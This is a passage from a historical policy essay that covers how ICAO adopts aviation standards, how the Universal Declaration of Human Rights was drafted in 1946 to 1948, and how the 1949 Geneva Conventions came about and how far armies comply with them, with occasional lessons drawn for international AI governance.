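Under Article 90, two thirds of the Council, ICAO's governing body, must vote for an annex, which means 24 members of a Council of 36 or 27 members of a Council of 40. The Council then sends the annex to every state. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that the Council chooses, unless a majority of the states (97 of the 193 parties) register disapproval. Amendments to an annex take effect in the same way, and no parliament has to ratify them. Shipping's tacit acceptance also treats a government's silence as agreement.

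The United States had stayed out of the Paris convention because a commission could change technical rules over a member's objection. Governments can also be outvoted under the Chicago Convention, but Article 38 lets a state keep its own rule if it finds a standard impracticable or thinks a different rule is necessary. The state must notify ICAO immediately or, for an amendment to a standard, within sixty days of the amendment's adoption. The Council must then tell all the other states about the difference.

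The high seas are the one place where a state cannot keep its own rules of the air. Article 12 requires aircraft there to follow the rules made under the convention. No country has sovereignty over the high seas, and two aircraft on a collision course cannot safely follow different rules about which should give way.

Article 33 gives states a reason to meet ICAO's standards even though they may depart from them. Each state must recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that another state issues to its own aircraft and crews, if the requirements for them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. This mutual recognition lets an airline fly to dozens of countries on documents from one government, and no country has to test every foreign pilot who lands there.

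If an aircraft or pilot falls short of a standard, Article 39 requires the certificate or licence to list each shortcoming. Article 40 then allows that aircraft or pilot to fly internationally only with the permission of every state whose territory they enter. A state that departs from a standard pays no fine, but its airlines may lose the automatic right to have their certificates and licences accepted abroad.

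### A new standard for pilots, from proposal to application

Suppose airline co-pilots keep mishandling stalls, in which a wing loses lift, and experts propose a standard requiring co-pilots to complete four hours of stall training in a simulator before they get a licence. The experts would sit on a panel whose members generally come from governments and industry, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

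Their draft goes to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body. States nominate its members and the Council appoints them for their knowledge of aeronautics. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, says in *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* that the commission handles 17 of the 19 annexes and normally meets for three nine-week sessions a year. According to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, the commission reviews the draft, asks states and industry for comments, revises the text and sends the Council a recommendation with an impact assessment and an implementation plan.

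All this usually takes about two years. *ICAO Amendment Process*, a guide to the later steps, gives the normal calendar after the Council votes. Together these figures give a timetable of about 32 months:

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Experts make the initial proposal |
| 0 to 24 | The panel and the commission draft, consult and revise |
| 24, usually March | The Council adopts the standard |
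| 26 | The sixty days for notice under Article 38 end |
| 28, usually July | The standard takes effect unless a majority of states have disapproved |
| 32, usually November | States should apply the standard or have notified ICAO of a difference |

The Council adopted standards on this schedule in spring 2025, covering communications, navigation, airports, heliports and weather services, as ADS's *ICAO updates air navigation and safety standards* (2025) reports.

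Suppose that one country, Arland, has only one simulator, so it can give its co-pilots only two hours of training. It files a difference, and ICAO informs the other states. Arland can go on licensing these co-pilots for domestic flights, but their licences must state that they had two hours of training instead of four. Its neighbour Borland refuses to admit them, but Corland, which depends on Arland's airline for most of its flights, gives permission. The airline now has to send fully trained crews to Borland, and may find it cheaper to rent simulator time abroad and train all its co-pilots fully.

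A fourth country, Dorland, thinks four hours is too little and requires eight. Its rule also differs from the standard, so it must notify ICAO, but every other state must accept its pilots because they exceed the minimum. Dorland must also accept foreign co-pilots who have only four hours. The international minimum therefore limits what a strict country can demand of foreigners. This benefits airlines, which would otherwise have to meet the strictest rule on their network.

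The standard would not apply in every cockpit in month 32. Under Article 42, ICAO's first qualification standard for a class of personnel does not apply at once to people licensed before its adoption or within the following year. It covers them only if their licences are still valid five years after adoption. Article 41 similarly exempts aircraft types whose makers submit a prototype for certification within three years of a new airworthiness standard. These provisions protect people and firms that invested under the old rules, but they also let aircraft built to older standards stay in service for decades.

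The rules are weakest when a fifth country promises four hours of training, gives none and tells no one. Its licences look valid, so other states have to accept them unless they can show that they aren't. Under Article 54, the Council must report violations to the other states, but in 1944 governments gave it no inspectors to find them. ICAO began to audit national authorities only in the 1990s.

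*ICAO Amendment Process* notes that a majority of states has never blocked an amendment. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because a government that dislikes a standard can file a difference by itself, which is much easier than persuading 96 others to object. Filing a difference also complies with the convention, so counting treaty violations is a poor way to measure how uniform aviation practice is.

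### Why four more Council seats took ten years

ICAO can change the annexes without ratification, but not the convention itself. Under Article 94, an amendment to the convention needs two thirds of the votes in the Assembly, where each member state has one vote. States must then ratify it. The Assembly decides how many ratifications are needed, which must be at least two thirds of all members.

On 6 October 2016, ICAO's members signed two amendments, one enlarging the Council from 36 seats to 40 and the other enlarging the Air Navigation Commission from 19 members to 21. Each needed 128 ratifications. ICAO announced that Ecuador supplied the last one on 12 June 2026 and that both amendments took effect immediately. Because of the enlargement, ICAO called a special session of the Assembly for November. *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members* (Gibertini, 2026) reports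 that the session elected Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye to the new Council seats, ten years after the vote to create them.

A standard usually applies about eight months after the Council adopts it, but the enlargement took 116 months from signature to entry into force, even though it didn't require any airline to buy equipment or any country to change its safety rules. Most governments also stood to gain a little from having more seats to compete for.

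The main cause was probably inattention. A government that ignores a treaty amendment under Article 94 delays it for everyone, whereas ignoring a new standard under Article 90 helps it take effect. Each of the 128 governments had to take the amendment through its own legal procedure, and few had reason to hurry over four seats that other countries might win. Article 94 lets the Assembly expel states that fail to ratify an important amendment in time, but expelling members over the size of a committee would have made little sense.

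Amendments made before 2016 were also slow to take effect. The Assembly approved enlarging the commission from 15 members to 19 in 1989 and the Council from 33 to 36 in 1990. Neither change was in force at the start of 2000, according to the foreword to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000). Negotiators who expect a technology to change quickly therefore have good reason to put technical details in annexes and keep the treaty for matters that can wait a decade.

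### Whether separating safety from commerce explains the success

People who want to copy ICAO for AI sometimes credit much of its success to the separation of safety rules from commercial rights in 1944. The newsletter Regroup Playbook recommends a similar split for AI, in which all countries would share safety rules while bilateral deals and smaller groups would handle disputes over export controls and computing power.

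This is largely right as an account of the negotiation. While the Americans and British argued over routes, subcommittees agreed on standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Fiorello La Guardia, New York's mayor and a member of the American delegation, joked to reporters, "Gentlemen, everybody is against bad weather." Wright's memorandum in October had made even the first four freedoms conditional on a general commercial settlement. If Britain had kept to that position and extended it to the technical rules, the conference might have produced nothing. Britain and the United States did not settle their commercial dispute until February 1946, when they reached a bilateral agreement.

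But the separation does not explain why almost every state eventually joined ICAO and adopted its standards. A rival explanation is that airlines cannot fly abroad without common rules. Most of the technical rules, such as those on radio phrases and aircraft markings, solve the kind of coordination problem that Downs and colleagues described, so a government gains little by breaking them. On this view, the technical rules would have succeeded without the separation, and the delegates could separate them from commerce because nobody wanted to fight over them.

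Common rules made international flying safer and cheaper, but some was possible without them. Between the wars, airlines crossed borders even though the United States and Germany were outside the Paris convention. By 1944, long-range aircraft and the prospect of far more traffic had made staying out a greater disadvantage. The Chicago Convention also dropped two terms that had put countries off in 1919. One allowed states to be bound by decisions they had voted against, and the other barred members from admitting outsiders' aircraft without special permission. Membership therefore depended partly on how the treaty was written, and the right to file a difference from a standard may have mattered as much as the separation of technical rules from commercial questions.

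The Soviet case is a problem for both explanations. The Soviet Union had accepted a purely technical body, and its aircraft needed common rules as much as anyone's, yet it stayed out for a quarter of a century for political reasons. The timing may have helped bring in other countries. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) argues that formal treaty commitments were more likely to succeed at the end of the Second World War than they are now. The Americans could also offer transport aircraft, which Berle promised on equal terms to countries that recognised "the right of friendly intercourse". No other conference tried to settle safety and commerce together under the same conditions, so nobody can measure how much each cause contributed.

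The most plausible explanation is that separating safety rules from the dispute over markets produced a treaty in 1944, and that airlines' need to operate abroad then kept governments in it. Only the separation would be easy to copy for AI. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and officials there can refuse it, but an AI model can serve users in another country over the internet even if the two governments share no safety rules. Governments could create a similar need by admitting only AI systems that met an agreed minimum, as Articles 33 and 40 do for aircraft and crews. Firms would then have to meet the safety rules to reach foreign customers, so negotiators could no longer keep those rules separate from the dispute over markets.

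## 1946 to 1948: how the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was written

The Chicago delegates agreed on aviation rules in 1944 by leaving routes and fares for later. On 10 December 1948, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by postponing the larger question of how to make governments respect the rights it listed. The Declaration's 30 articles range from fair trials and free speech to work, education and paid holidays.

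The United Nations Charter of 1945 made promoting human rights one of the organisation's purposes, as Columbia University's *Drafting History* sets out, but did not define those rights. In June 1946 the UN's Economic and Social Council created a Commission on Human Rights, according to United Nations Archives. Eleanor Roosevelt, the widow of the wartime US president, chaired the 18-member commission.

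### From Humphrey's outline to Cassin's redraft

The commission first met in January 1947 and asked its three officers to prepare a text. They were Roosevelt, the Chinese diplomat and scholar P. C. Chang, and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik. Hobbins recounts in *Rene Cassin and the Daughter of Time* that Malik wanted to start from Christian thought, especially that of Thomas Aquinas. Chang wanted a broader approach, and joked that John Humphrey, the Canadian lawyer who directed the UN secretariat's human rights division, should spend six months in China studying Confucianism before helping them. Roosevelt felt out of her depth. The officers left the drafting to Humphrey.

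Humphrey drew on earlier proposals, including those by the novelist H. G. Wells and the American Law Institute. He also used a draft by the Chilean jurist Alejandro Álvarez and a collection of the world's constitutions, according to openDemocracy's *How human rights went global*. In six weeks he produced an outline of 48 articles, and his staff added 408 pages of supporting documents.

Soviet delegates objected to leaving the work to three people, so in March Roosevelt formed a committee of eight states that included France and the Soviet Union. On 13 June a working group of this committee asked René Cassin, the French delegate, to turn Humphrey's outline into a declaration. He wrote the draft over the weekend and handed it in on Monday 16 June.

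Cassin received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1968 for his work on the Declaration, and he claimed to be the sole author of its first draft. But Hobbins compared the French versions of Humphrey's and Cassin's drafts and found some articles almost word for word the same. Cassin did add a new opening article, which said that human beings should regard one another as brothers. Authorship matters because, if Humphrey supplied most of the contents, they came from many countries' laws and proposals rather than from one French lawyer's idea of what rights people have.

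The commission completed a full draft in Geneva that December, sent it to governments for comment, and adopted a revised version on 18 June 1948, according to EBSCO. On 30 September Roosevelt presented it to the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with social and humanitarian matters and includes every member state. Malik chaired the debate. The committee went through the text line by line in more than 80 meetings, and Malik limited speeches to three minutes to keep delegates from blocking the declaration with long speeches, according to EachOther's *70 years on from the universal declaration of human rights*.

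### A declaration first and a treaty later

While Humphrey was still writing, the commission debated whether to split the planned bill of rights into a declaration and a binding convention. Britain, India and Australia wanted a treaty, and Australia also proposed an international court of human rights. The United States and the Soviet Union preferred to begin with a declaration. A treaty would have needed the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, where southern members defended racial segregation. The Soviet government regarded outside enforcement as interference in its affairs.

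In Geneva the commission gave the declaration, the convention and enforcement to three separate working groups. Only the declaration was ready in time for the Assembly of 1948. The delegates took care not to let it impose duties on states. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines objected that mentioning the Declaration in an article on bringing national laws into line with UN principles would imply that states had to implement it. According to the UN minutes, Cassin agreed to delete the mention. The commission had also decided in 1947 that it had no power to act on the complaints it was receiving from around the world.

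Some governments accepted the Declaration only as a first step. New Zealand's delegate told the Assembly that the UN would not have met its obligations until it also had a covenant and effective means of carrying it out. Lakshmi Menon of India called the covenant "the most important document", according to the United Nations' *Hundred and Eighty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1948), the record of the final afternoon's debate. That night the Assembly voted 44 to 0, with 8 abstentions, to have the commission continue drafting the covenant. States did not adopt the resulting treaties, the two covenants on human rights, until 1966.

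Postponing the treaty almost certainly saved the Declaration. The Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin as the delegates met, and governments needed 18 more years to agree on binding texts. But because the treaty was postponed, the vote for the Declaration is poor evidence of what governments were willing to do. By Downs and colleagues' test, a text that requires no change in conduct has no depth, however many states support it. Governments followed the same order with AI, adopting declarations of principle years before the first treaty.

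### Agreement on wording without agreement on reasons

In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, asked roughly 150 thinkers what human rights are based on. Those who replied included Mohandas Gandhi, Aldous Huxley and the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce. In his introduction to the published replies, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that someone had been astonished to see supporters of opposed ideologies agree on a list of rights. The supporters answered that "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why." Maritain thought that people could agree on practical conclusions while each group kept its own justification for them.

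His remark describes the drafting well, but the survey did not cause the agreement. UNESCO's committee met to study the replies at the end of June 1947, after both Humphrey and Cassin had finished their drafts. These dates do not fit the account in *The Long and Influential Life of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, which presents the work as passing from a committee of philosophers to the commission. The commission then declined to circulate UNESCO's report. Mark Goodale, an anthropologist who republished the replies in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), found that most of them came from Europe and North America.

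The drafters reached the same solution independently, mainly by deleting text. The commission's draft of Article 1 described human beings as "endowed by nature with reason and conscience". Brazil's delegation wanted to add that God had created them in his image. Chang replied that the Chinese were a large part of humanity and had different traditions, but that he had not asked for those to be included. The Third Committee left God out and removed "by nature". The remaining wording was compatible with both Malik's belief that God had endowed people with reason and an atheist's belief that evolution had.

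The word "conscience" also came partly from Chang. He had proposed adding to "reason" a Confucian idea that he translated as "two-man-mindedness", meaning awareness of other people, and the drafters chose "conscience" as the nearest English equivalent. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate to the commission, is usually credited with changing "all men" at the start of the article to "all human beings" (Malay Mail, 2023). The French text needed less correction because Cassin had written *êtres humains* from the beginning.

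This way of drafting works only while nobody has to apply the words to a hard case. In his last speech to the Assembly, Chang asked for tolerance of all beliefs and for clear ideas in precise terms. Those two aims conflict when people can agree on a phrase only because each reads it differently.

### The disputed right to change religion

Article 18, on religion, began as one line in Humphrey's outline, which provided for freedom of conscience, belief and worship. Cassin described freedom of thought and belief as absolute and sacred, and allowed limits only on outward practice. Malik then had the drafting committee add the right to change one's belief. His country, Lebanon, had long sheltered people who had fled religious persecution, some of them converts.

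By June 1948 the commission had settled on a text in which freedom of religion included "freedom to change his religion or belief". It appears as Article 16 in the United Nations' *Draft International Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), which lists the amendments governments proposed. Saudi Arabia moved to delete the words on changing religion. Its delegate argued that missionaries had often prepared the way for foreign political control, and asked Cassin how France's Muslim subjects would take the article. Cassin answered that respect for freedom of thought and religion was a French tradition, and that his government would do nothing to weaken Muslims' attachment to Islam. The United Nations record shows that the Third Committee rejected the Saudi amendment and adopted the article by 38 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions. The committee changed the French version but left the English as it was.

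When the article on religion reached the full Assembly, Muslim governments disagreed about it. Egypt's delegate said that people often changed religion under outside pressure or for unworthy purposes, such as getting a divorce, and that the article might encourage missionaries. He also had reservations about the article on marriage, because Egypt restricted marriages between Muslim women and men of other faiths, but he voted for the Declaration. Mohammed Zafrullah Khan of Pakistan supported the religion article without reservation, arguing that the Koran leaves people free to believe or disbelieve. He said that Islam seeks converts and so recognises the right of other religions to do the same. France voted for the same text, citing its national tradition. The article passed by 45 votes to 0, with 4 abstentions.

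The dispute returned when states began to negotiate the binding covenant. According to a later United Nations record, a Saudi delegate brought up Khan's personal beliefs, and Pakistan's Begum Aziz Ahmed had to insist that Khan had spoken for his government. Governments had accepted the clearer freedom to change religion in the Declaration, which did not bind them, but the covenant of 1966 replaced it with a freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion.

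### The vote and the eight abstentions

Before the final vote, the Soviet Union asked the Assembly to put off the Declaration for a year and lost by 45 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions. Delegates then voted on each article separately and adopted 23 of the 30 unanimously, according to the roll calls in the United Nations' *183rd plenary meeting* (1948). The whole text passed shortly before midnight by 48 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. Honduras and Yemen were absent.

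Six of the eight states that abstained were communist: the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. They wanted a ban on fascist propaganda, protection for national minorities, and an article requiring national laws to guarantee the rights. Yugoslavia's delegate complained about the text's treatment of people as isolated individuals and its limited coverage of social rights. Byelorussia's delegate objected that the articles on information and free movement did not allow limits that a state might find necessary. Andrei Vyshinsky, for the Soviet Union, said that state and individual could not be in conflict in a country without rival classes, though his government was then holding more than two million people in labour camps and colonies.

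Saudi Arabia abstained after losing the argument over changing religion. It had also opposed the article on equal rights in marriage.

South Africa's government had come to power that May on a programme of apartheid. Its delegate, Andrews, assured the Assembly that South African law already gave everyone the fundamental rights without distinction of race. He objected to including economic and social rights, such as a right to employment, and feared that the Declaration would bind states after all. He argued that governments would treat it as the official definition of the human rights that the Charter mentions but does not list, and that the Assembly could then discuss and even condemn what states regarded as their own affairs.

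Poland's delegate, by contrast, saw no urgency in adopting principles that no government would have to carry out. He was right about the next two decades, but Andrews better predicted what followed.

### Was it universal?

The American Anthropological Association challenged the idea of a universal declaration in 1947, before the text was finished. In a statement that Melville Herskovits drafted for its board, the association asked how such a document could avoid being a list of Western values. It argued that people become who they are through their culture and that science has no way to rank cultures, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures too. The anthropologist Julian Steward replied in 1948 that anyone who applied this argument consistently would also have to tolerate conquest and persecution. The association also treated each culture as if its members agreed, although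 Egypt and Pakistan could not agree even on what Islam required. It later changed its position and endorsed human rights in a 1999 declaration.

A more damaging objection is that colonised peoples had no vote. Only four African states belonged to the UN, and one of them was South Africa. India and Pakistan had been independent for 16 months. The Third Committee had adopted a separate article stating that the rights applied equally to people in colonies. On the last night Britain moved to replace it with a paragraph forbidding distinctions based on a territory's status, and won by 29 votes to 17, with 10 abstentions. The new paragraph still covered colonial peoples, but Yugoslavia's delegate protested that its general wording about equality weakened an explicit promise to them.

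The states that did vote were more varied than the objection suggests. Latin American governments cast 19 of the 48 votes in favour, Asian and African governments cast 15, and the other 14 came from Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights: Origins, Drafting and Intent* (1999), the philosopher Johannes Morsink used the meeting records to show that smaller states, communist delegates and women's advocates contributed a great deal, and that many articles responded to specific Nazi crimes. Kenyans and Algerians still had no say. The best evidence of their consent came in 1960, when many new African members joined in an Assembly declaration against colonialism that called on all states to observe the Universal Declaration "faithfully and strictly".

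### How a non-binding text gained legal weight

The legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon, in *A World Made New* (2001), treats 1948 as the founding moment of modern human rights. The historian Samuel Moyn disputes this in *The Last Utopia* (2010). He argues that few people took much notice of the Declaration at the time, that anticolonial movements wanted independence more than individual rights, and that human rights became a popular cause only in the 1970s. He points out that the *New York Times* used the phrase "human rights" nearly five times as often in 1977 as in any earlier year.

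Moyn's evidence about public attention is strong, and it is a good reason not to expect a declaration to change politics quickly. His evidence about law is weaker, because the Declaration was in legal use much earlier. The binding human rights convention that European governments signed in 1950 cites it in the first lines. India's constitution of the same year contains many of the same rights, but these may not have come from the Declaration, since Indian delegates had worked on both texts at once.

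Constitutions gave the Declaration legal force country by country. In a survey published in 1995, the lawyer Hurst Hannum found that the Declaration had inspired the lists of rights in at least 90 national constitutions since 1948. Spain went further in 1978 and required its courts to interpret constitutional rights in line with the Declaration.

Courts elsewhere used the Declaration as evidence of customary law. In *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), a Paraguayan family went to court in New York to sue a police officer for torturing a 17-year-old boy to death in Paraguay. The appeals court cited the Declaration, among other texts, to show that international law now forbade torture everywhere, and let the case go ahead. But a right listed in the Declaration becomes customary law only if states treat it as binding, as they do with the bans on torture and slavery but not with the right to paid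 holidays. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Declaration does not by itself impose legal obligations.

As South Africa's delegate had feared, the General Assembly also used the Declaration against apartheid. It cited the Declaration in repeated resolutions from the 1950s, but South Africa kept apartheid until the 1990s.

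## 1949: the four Geneva Conventions and how far armies obey them

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in December 1948 without a treaty to back it up. On 12 August 1949, a conference of 59 states in Geneva finished four binding treaties on the treatment of people in war. These Geneva Conventions replaced the existing treaties on wounded soldiers and prisoners and added the first treaty devoted to civilians.

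### Why civilians had no treaty in 1939

Two conventions of 1929 protected wounded soldiers and prisoners of war. Civilians had only some general articles on occupation in the Hague regulations of 1907. The ICRC drafted a treaty to fill the gap, and an international Red Cross conference in Tokyo approved the draft in 1934. The draft covered civilians stranded in an enemy country and people living under occupation. It would have barred an occupying army from killing hostages, and from moving people out of the country except to get them away from the fighting.

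Only a diplomatic conference could turn the draft into a treaty, and governments were slow to hold one. The Swiss government planned it for early 1940, but by then Europe was at war. The ICRC asked the warring governments to apply the draft. They agreed only to treat enemy civilians interned on their own territory much like prisoners of war, which did not help people in occupied countries.

A treaty might not have saved many of them. Germany had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, but that convention bound its parties only toward one another, and the Soviet Union had not joined. Germany used this as an excuse to let about three million Soviet prisoners die, although customary law still required it to treat them humanely. The Tokyo draft covered only enemy nationals, so it would not have helped German Jews.

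The ICRC began new drafts in 1945. The historian van Dijk (2022) recounts that critics were attacking it for doing little for Jewish civilians and Soviet prisoners. The ICRC showed its plans to national Red Cross societies in 1946, to government experts in 1947 and to a Red Cross conference in Stockholm in August 1948. The Soviet Union stayed away from the last two meetings.

Jean Pictet, who led the drafting, followed the work of Eleanor Roosevelt's commission on human rights and attended some of its meetings. His draft on civilians banned collective punishment and required humane treatment "in all circumstances". But he also believed the drafts had to be realistic, and said that "nothing is more dangerous than unbridled humanitarianism".

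Van Dijk argues that governments came to Geneva to prepare for new wars as well as to learn from the last one. He thinks these preparations help explain why the conference succeeded. The conference suggests that rivals can agree on rules even when tension is high, since the Soviet blockade of West Berlin ended only in May 1949, while the conference was in session.

### What the four conventions cover

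| Convention | Whom it protects | Examples of its rules | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wounded and sick soldiers on land | Armies must collect and treat the wounded of both sides and spare medical units | The conventions of 1864, 1906 and 1929 |
| Second | Wounded, sick and shipwrecked sailors and soldiers at sea | Navies must search for survivors and spare hospital ships | A Hague convention of 1907 |
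| Third | Prisoners of war | Captors must feed and house prisoners, may not torture them for information, and must release them when the fighting ends | The convention of 1929 |
| Fourth | Civilians in enemy hands | Occupiers may not take hostages, deport people or punish whole communities | General articles in the Hague regulations |

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Preparing for War* notes that several articles are the same in all four treaties. Lawyers call these the common articles. Common Article 2 applies the conventions to any armed conflict between countries that have joined them, even if neither declares war.

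### Common Article 3 and the bargain over civil wars

Earlier Geneva treaties applied only to wars between states. A government facing a rebellion could treat captured rebels purely as criminals, and most governments wanted to keep that power. The Stockholm draft proposed extending the conventions to internal conflicts.

The political scientist Mantilla (2020) used archives from several countries to reconstruct what happened next. A group of small European states and a few Latin American ones arrived ready to accept the extension, with the Spanish Civil War in mind. Britain and France opposed it. Both faced growing tension in their African and Asian colonies and worried about unrest at home. They warned the other delegations that the rule would encourage and protect rebels, but the warnings did not work.

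The Soviet Union and its allies pressed hardest for rules on internal conflict, and they scorned Britain and France as opponents of humanitarian law. The British and French saw the hypocrisy in this, but the press was covering the conference, and they were embarrassed to find themselves nearly alone. Britain almost walked out, according to a review of van Dijk's book in Just Security.

Mantilla calls this kind of pressure "forum isolation". In *Forum Isolation* (2018) he argues that it made Britain and France change their tactics without changing their views. Both delegations obtained more flexible instructions, then took the lead in drafting. They could satisfy the humanitarians with strong protections and still guard their own interests, as long as the text left unclear when those protections applied.

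Common Article 3 covers people who take no active part in the fighting, including soldiers and rebels who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. It forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking, degrading treatment, and sentences or executions without a proper trial. It also requires each side to collect and care for the wounded. These rules apply in an "armed conflict not of an international character", a term the article does not define. Britain and France used this gap to avoid applying the article in Kenya, Aden and Algeria, and other governments have avoided it by calling their wars "troubles", "disturbances" or "terrorism".

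In his book *Lawmaking under Pressure*, Mantilla tests this account against the usual explanations for treaties. Powerful states did not impose the rule, since two of them fought it. The rule was not a bargain with rebels for mutual restraint either, because a government must comply even if the rebels do not. Moral argument alone did not persuade the opponents, since they worked to keep the rule's scope vague.

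The archives make this a convincing explanation of why Britain and France gave way. But embarrassment had limits as a tool, because isolation got the two governments to accept a text that they had made sure would require little of them. Downs and colleagues would call that a shallow agreement, at least in its first decades.

Courts later strengthened Common Article 3. In 1986 the International Court of Justice treated it as a minimum standard for every armed conflict. In 1995 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined "armed conflict", which the drafters had avoided doing, to include prolonged armed violence between a government and organised armed groups. A government can still deny that it is fighting an armed conflict, but it now has to argue against an accepted test.

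### What the conventions left out

Pictet wanted new rules against indiscriminate bombing. The Nuremberg trials had not addressed the terror bombing of cities, and he feared that governments would take this as permission. Max Huber, a former ICRC president, expected Britain and the United States to resist fiercely. Both had built large bomber fleets and opposed such rules before.

Huber's side won, and the ICRC took bombing off the agenda until after 1949. The Swiss government promised Britain and the United States not to raise questions that the two countries considered political, so that they would not leave the conference. The Fourth Convention forbids attacks on civilian hospitals and lets governments set up safety zones, but it has no general rule on how an air force may bomb a city. States adopted one only in a 1977 protocol.

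The conventions did not cover nuclear weapons, for the same reason. The Soviet delegation proposed a resolution against weapons of mass destruction, and the conference voted that the subject was outside its remit. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb later that month.

The other large omission was people persecuted by their own government. Pictet's team discussed covering political prisoners, with German Jews plainly in mind, but the ICRC decided against it. Huber argued that protection would work only where states could expect the same in return, and no foreign government could reciprocate for how a state treated its own citizens. The Fourth Convention therefore mainly protects civilians in the hands of a state other than their own. Its main protections would not have covered the first victims of the murder of Europe's Jews, which is often cited as the reason for the convention.

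### The machinery of enforcement

The 1949 conventions provide for penalties and a monitor, which the 1864 convention lacked, but governments have used some parts far more than others.

The most demanding part is the duty to prosecute grave breaches, which include wilful killing, torture, biological experiments and taking civilian hostages. Every party must make these acts crimes, search for suspects of any nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another party that will. But national courts hardly used these powers for four decades. One of the first convictions came in 1994, when a Danish court sentenced Refik Sarić, a refugee, for violence against prisoners in a camp in Bosnia. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the United Nations created in 1993, also tried people for grave breaches.

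Governments had little reason to act sooner. Trying their own soldiers is unpopular, and trying a foreign officer risks a dispute with his government. The duty to prosecute also applies only to wars between states and to occupations. States did not classify violations of Common Article 3 as grave breaches, though international courts have punished such violations since the 1990s.

Protecting powers have almost disappeared. A protecting power is a neutral state that looks after one side's citizens when they are under the other's control, and the conventions give its delegates the right to visit prison camps. Switzerland filled this role for dozens of governments in the Second World War. Since 1949 states have appointed protecting powers in only about five conflicts, most recently the Falklands War of 1982. Both sides must agree on the choice, and a government that denies being at war or does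 not recognise its enemy will not agree.

The ICRC has taken over most of this work. In wars between states, its delegates have the right to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and to speak with them in private. They report their findings to the detaining government and normally don't publish them, because a government that expects publicity may stop the visits. In civil wars, the ICRC can only offer its services, and either side can refuse.

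ICRC visits are the most heavily used means of checking compliance with the Conventions, but even where the ICRC has a right to visit, it needs the consent of the government it is inspecting. In October 2022, nearly eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it complained publicly that it still could not reach all the prisoners of war.

Reciprocity, the practice of treating an enemy as the enemy treats one's own people, is older than the 1949 Conventions. *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Peeler, 2016) describes retaliation in kind as historically central to the laws of war. The threat can restrain both sides, but carrying it out means harming people who did nothing wrong. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) gives an example from Fukuoka, Japan, where American bombers destroyed 22% of the city's buildings in June 1945.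 On 15 August, after the emperor had announced the surrender, Japanese officers there beheaded seventeen captured airmen. They acted under a law meant to deter air raids, although the raids had already ended.

The 1949 conventions forbid reprisals against the people they protect. A state may not starve its prisoners even if the enemy starves the prisoners it holds. Governments thus gave up the oldest way of enforcing the laws of war without replacing it with a dependable one.

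### What the statistics show

Two American research projects tested whether the laws of war change conduct, and they seem to disagree.

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied how many civilians each side killed intentionally in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than states that had not. This held for democracies and for wars in which both sides had joined. It also held when they left out the two world wars, or all occupations.

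Strategy predicted the killing of civilians much better. Valentino and colleagues recorded the share of each war that each side spent on attrition or guerrilla fighting. The Boers, for example, fought Britain in open battle from October 1899, then as guerrillas from July 1900 until May 1902, so their score is 70%. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars, and when they had expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues conclude that leaders target civilians when they expect doing so to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war economy.

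Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) reached a more hopeful result. It found that democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to comply with it, while ratification does not affect other states' behavior. When both sides have ratified, each responds more strongly to what the other does.

Morrow's 2009 book draft describes how he and Hyeran Jo measured compliance in wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They scored how each side treated each enemy on nine subjects, such as prisoners, civilians, ceasefires and chemical weapons. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, they rated 41% as full compliance, 32% as high (only minor violations or infrequent major ones) and 21% as low. In the remaining 6%, the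 state ignored the rules.

Enemies tended to behave alike. In a wider set of 1,066 cases, the two sides had the same rating in 580, and they were more than one level apart in only 76. This could mean that each side copied the other, or that some wars are more brutal for everyone. Morrow used statistical methods to separate these explanations, but his scores cover whole wars, so they cannot show who retaliated for what.

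In Morrow's data too, a simple comparison showed almost no difference in compliance between states that had ratified and states that had not. Ratification's effects appeared only after he controlled for the subject of the rule, the type of government and the enemy's conduct. With those controls, states responded 28 to 162% more strongly to an enemy's violations when both sides had ratified, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty had the worst record of any group. Bombing accounts for about a third of that gap, because democracies ran most of the large bombing campaigns and Morrow counts bombing as a subject with no ratified treaty.

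The two projects conflict less than they appear to, mainly because they measured different things. Valentino and colleagues counted civilian deaths, while Morrow's main analysis combined the treatment of civilians with seven other subjects, and civilians came last in his ranking of compliance. A captured soldier has some protection because his own army also holds prisoners and could retaliate against them, but civilians often lack that protection. Treaties could therefore improve the treatment of prisoners without reducing civilian deaths.

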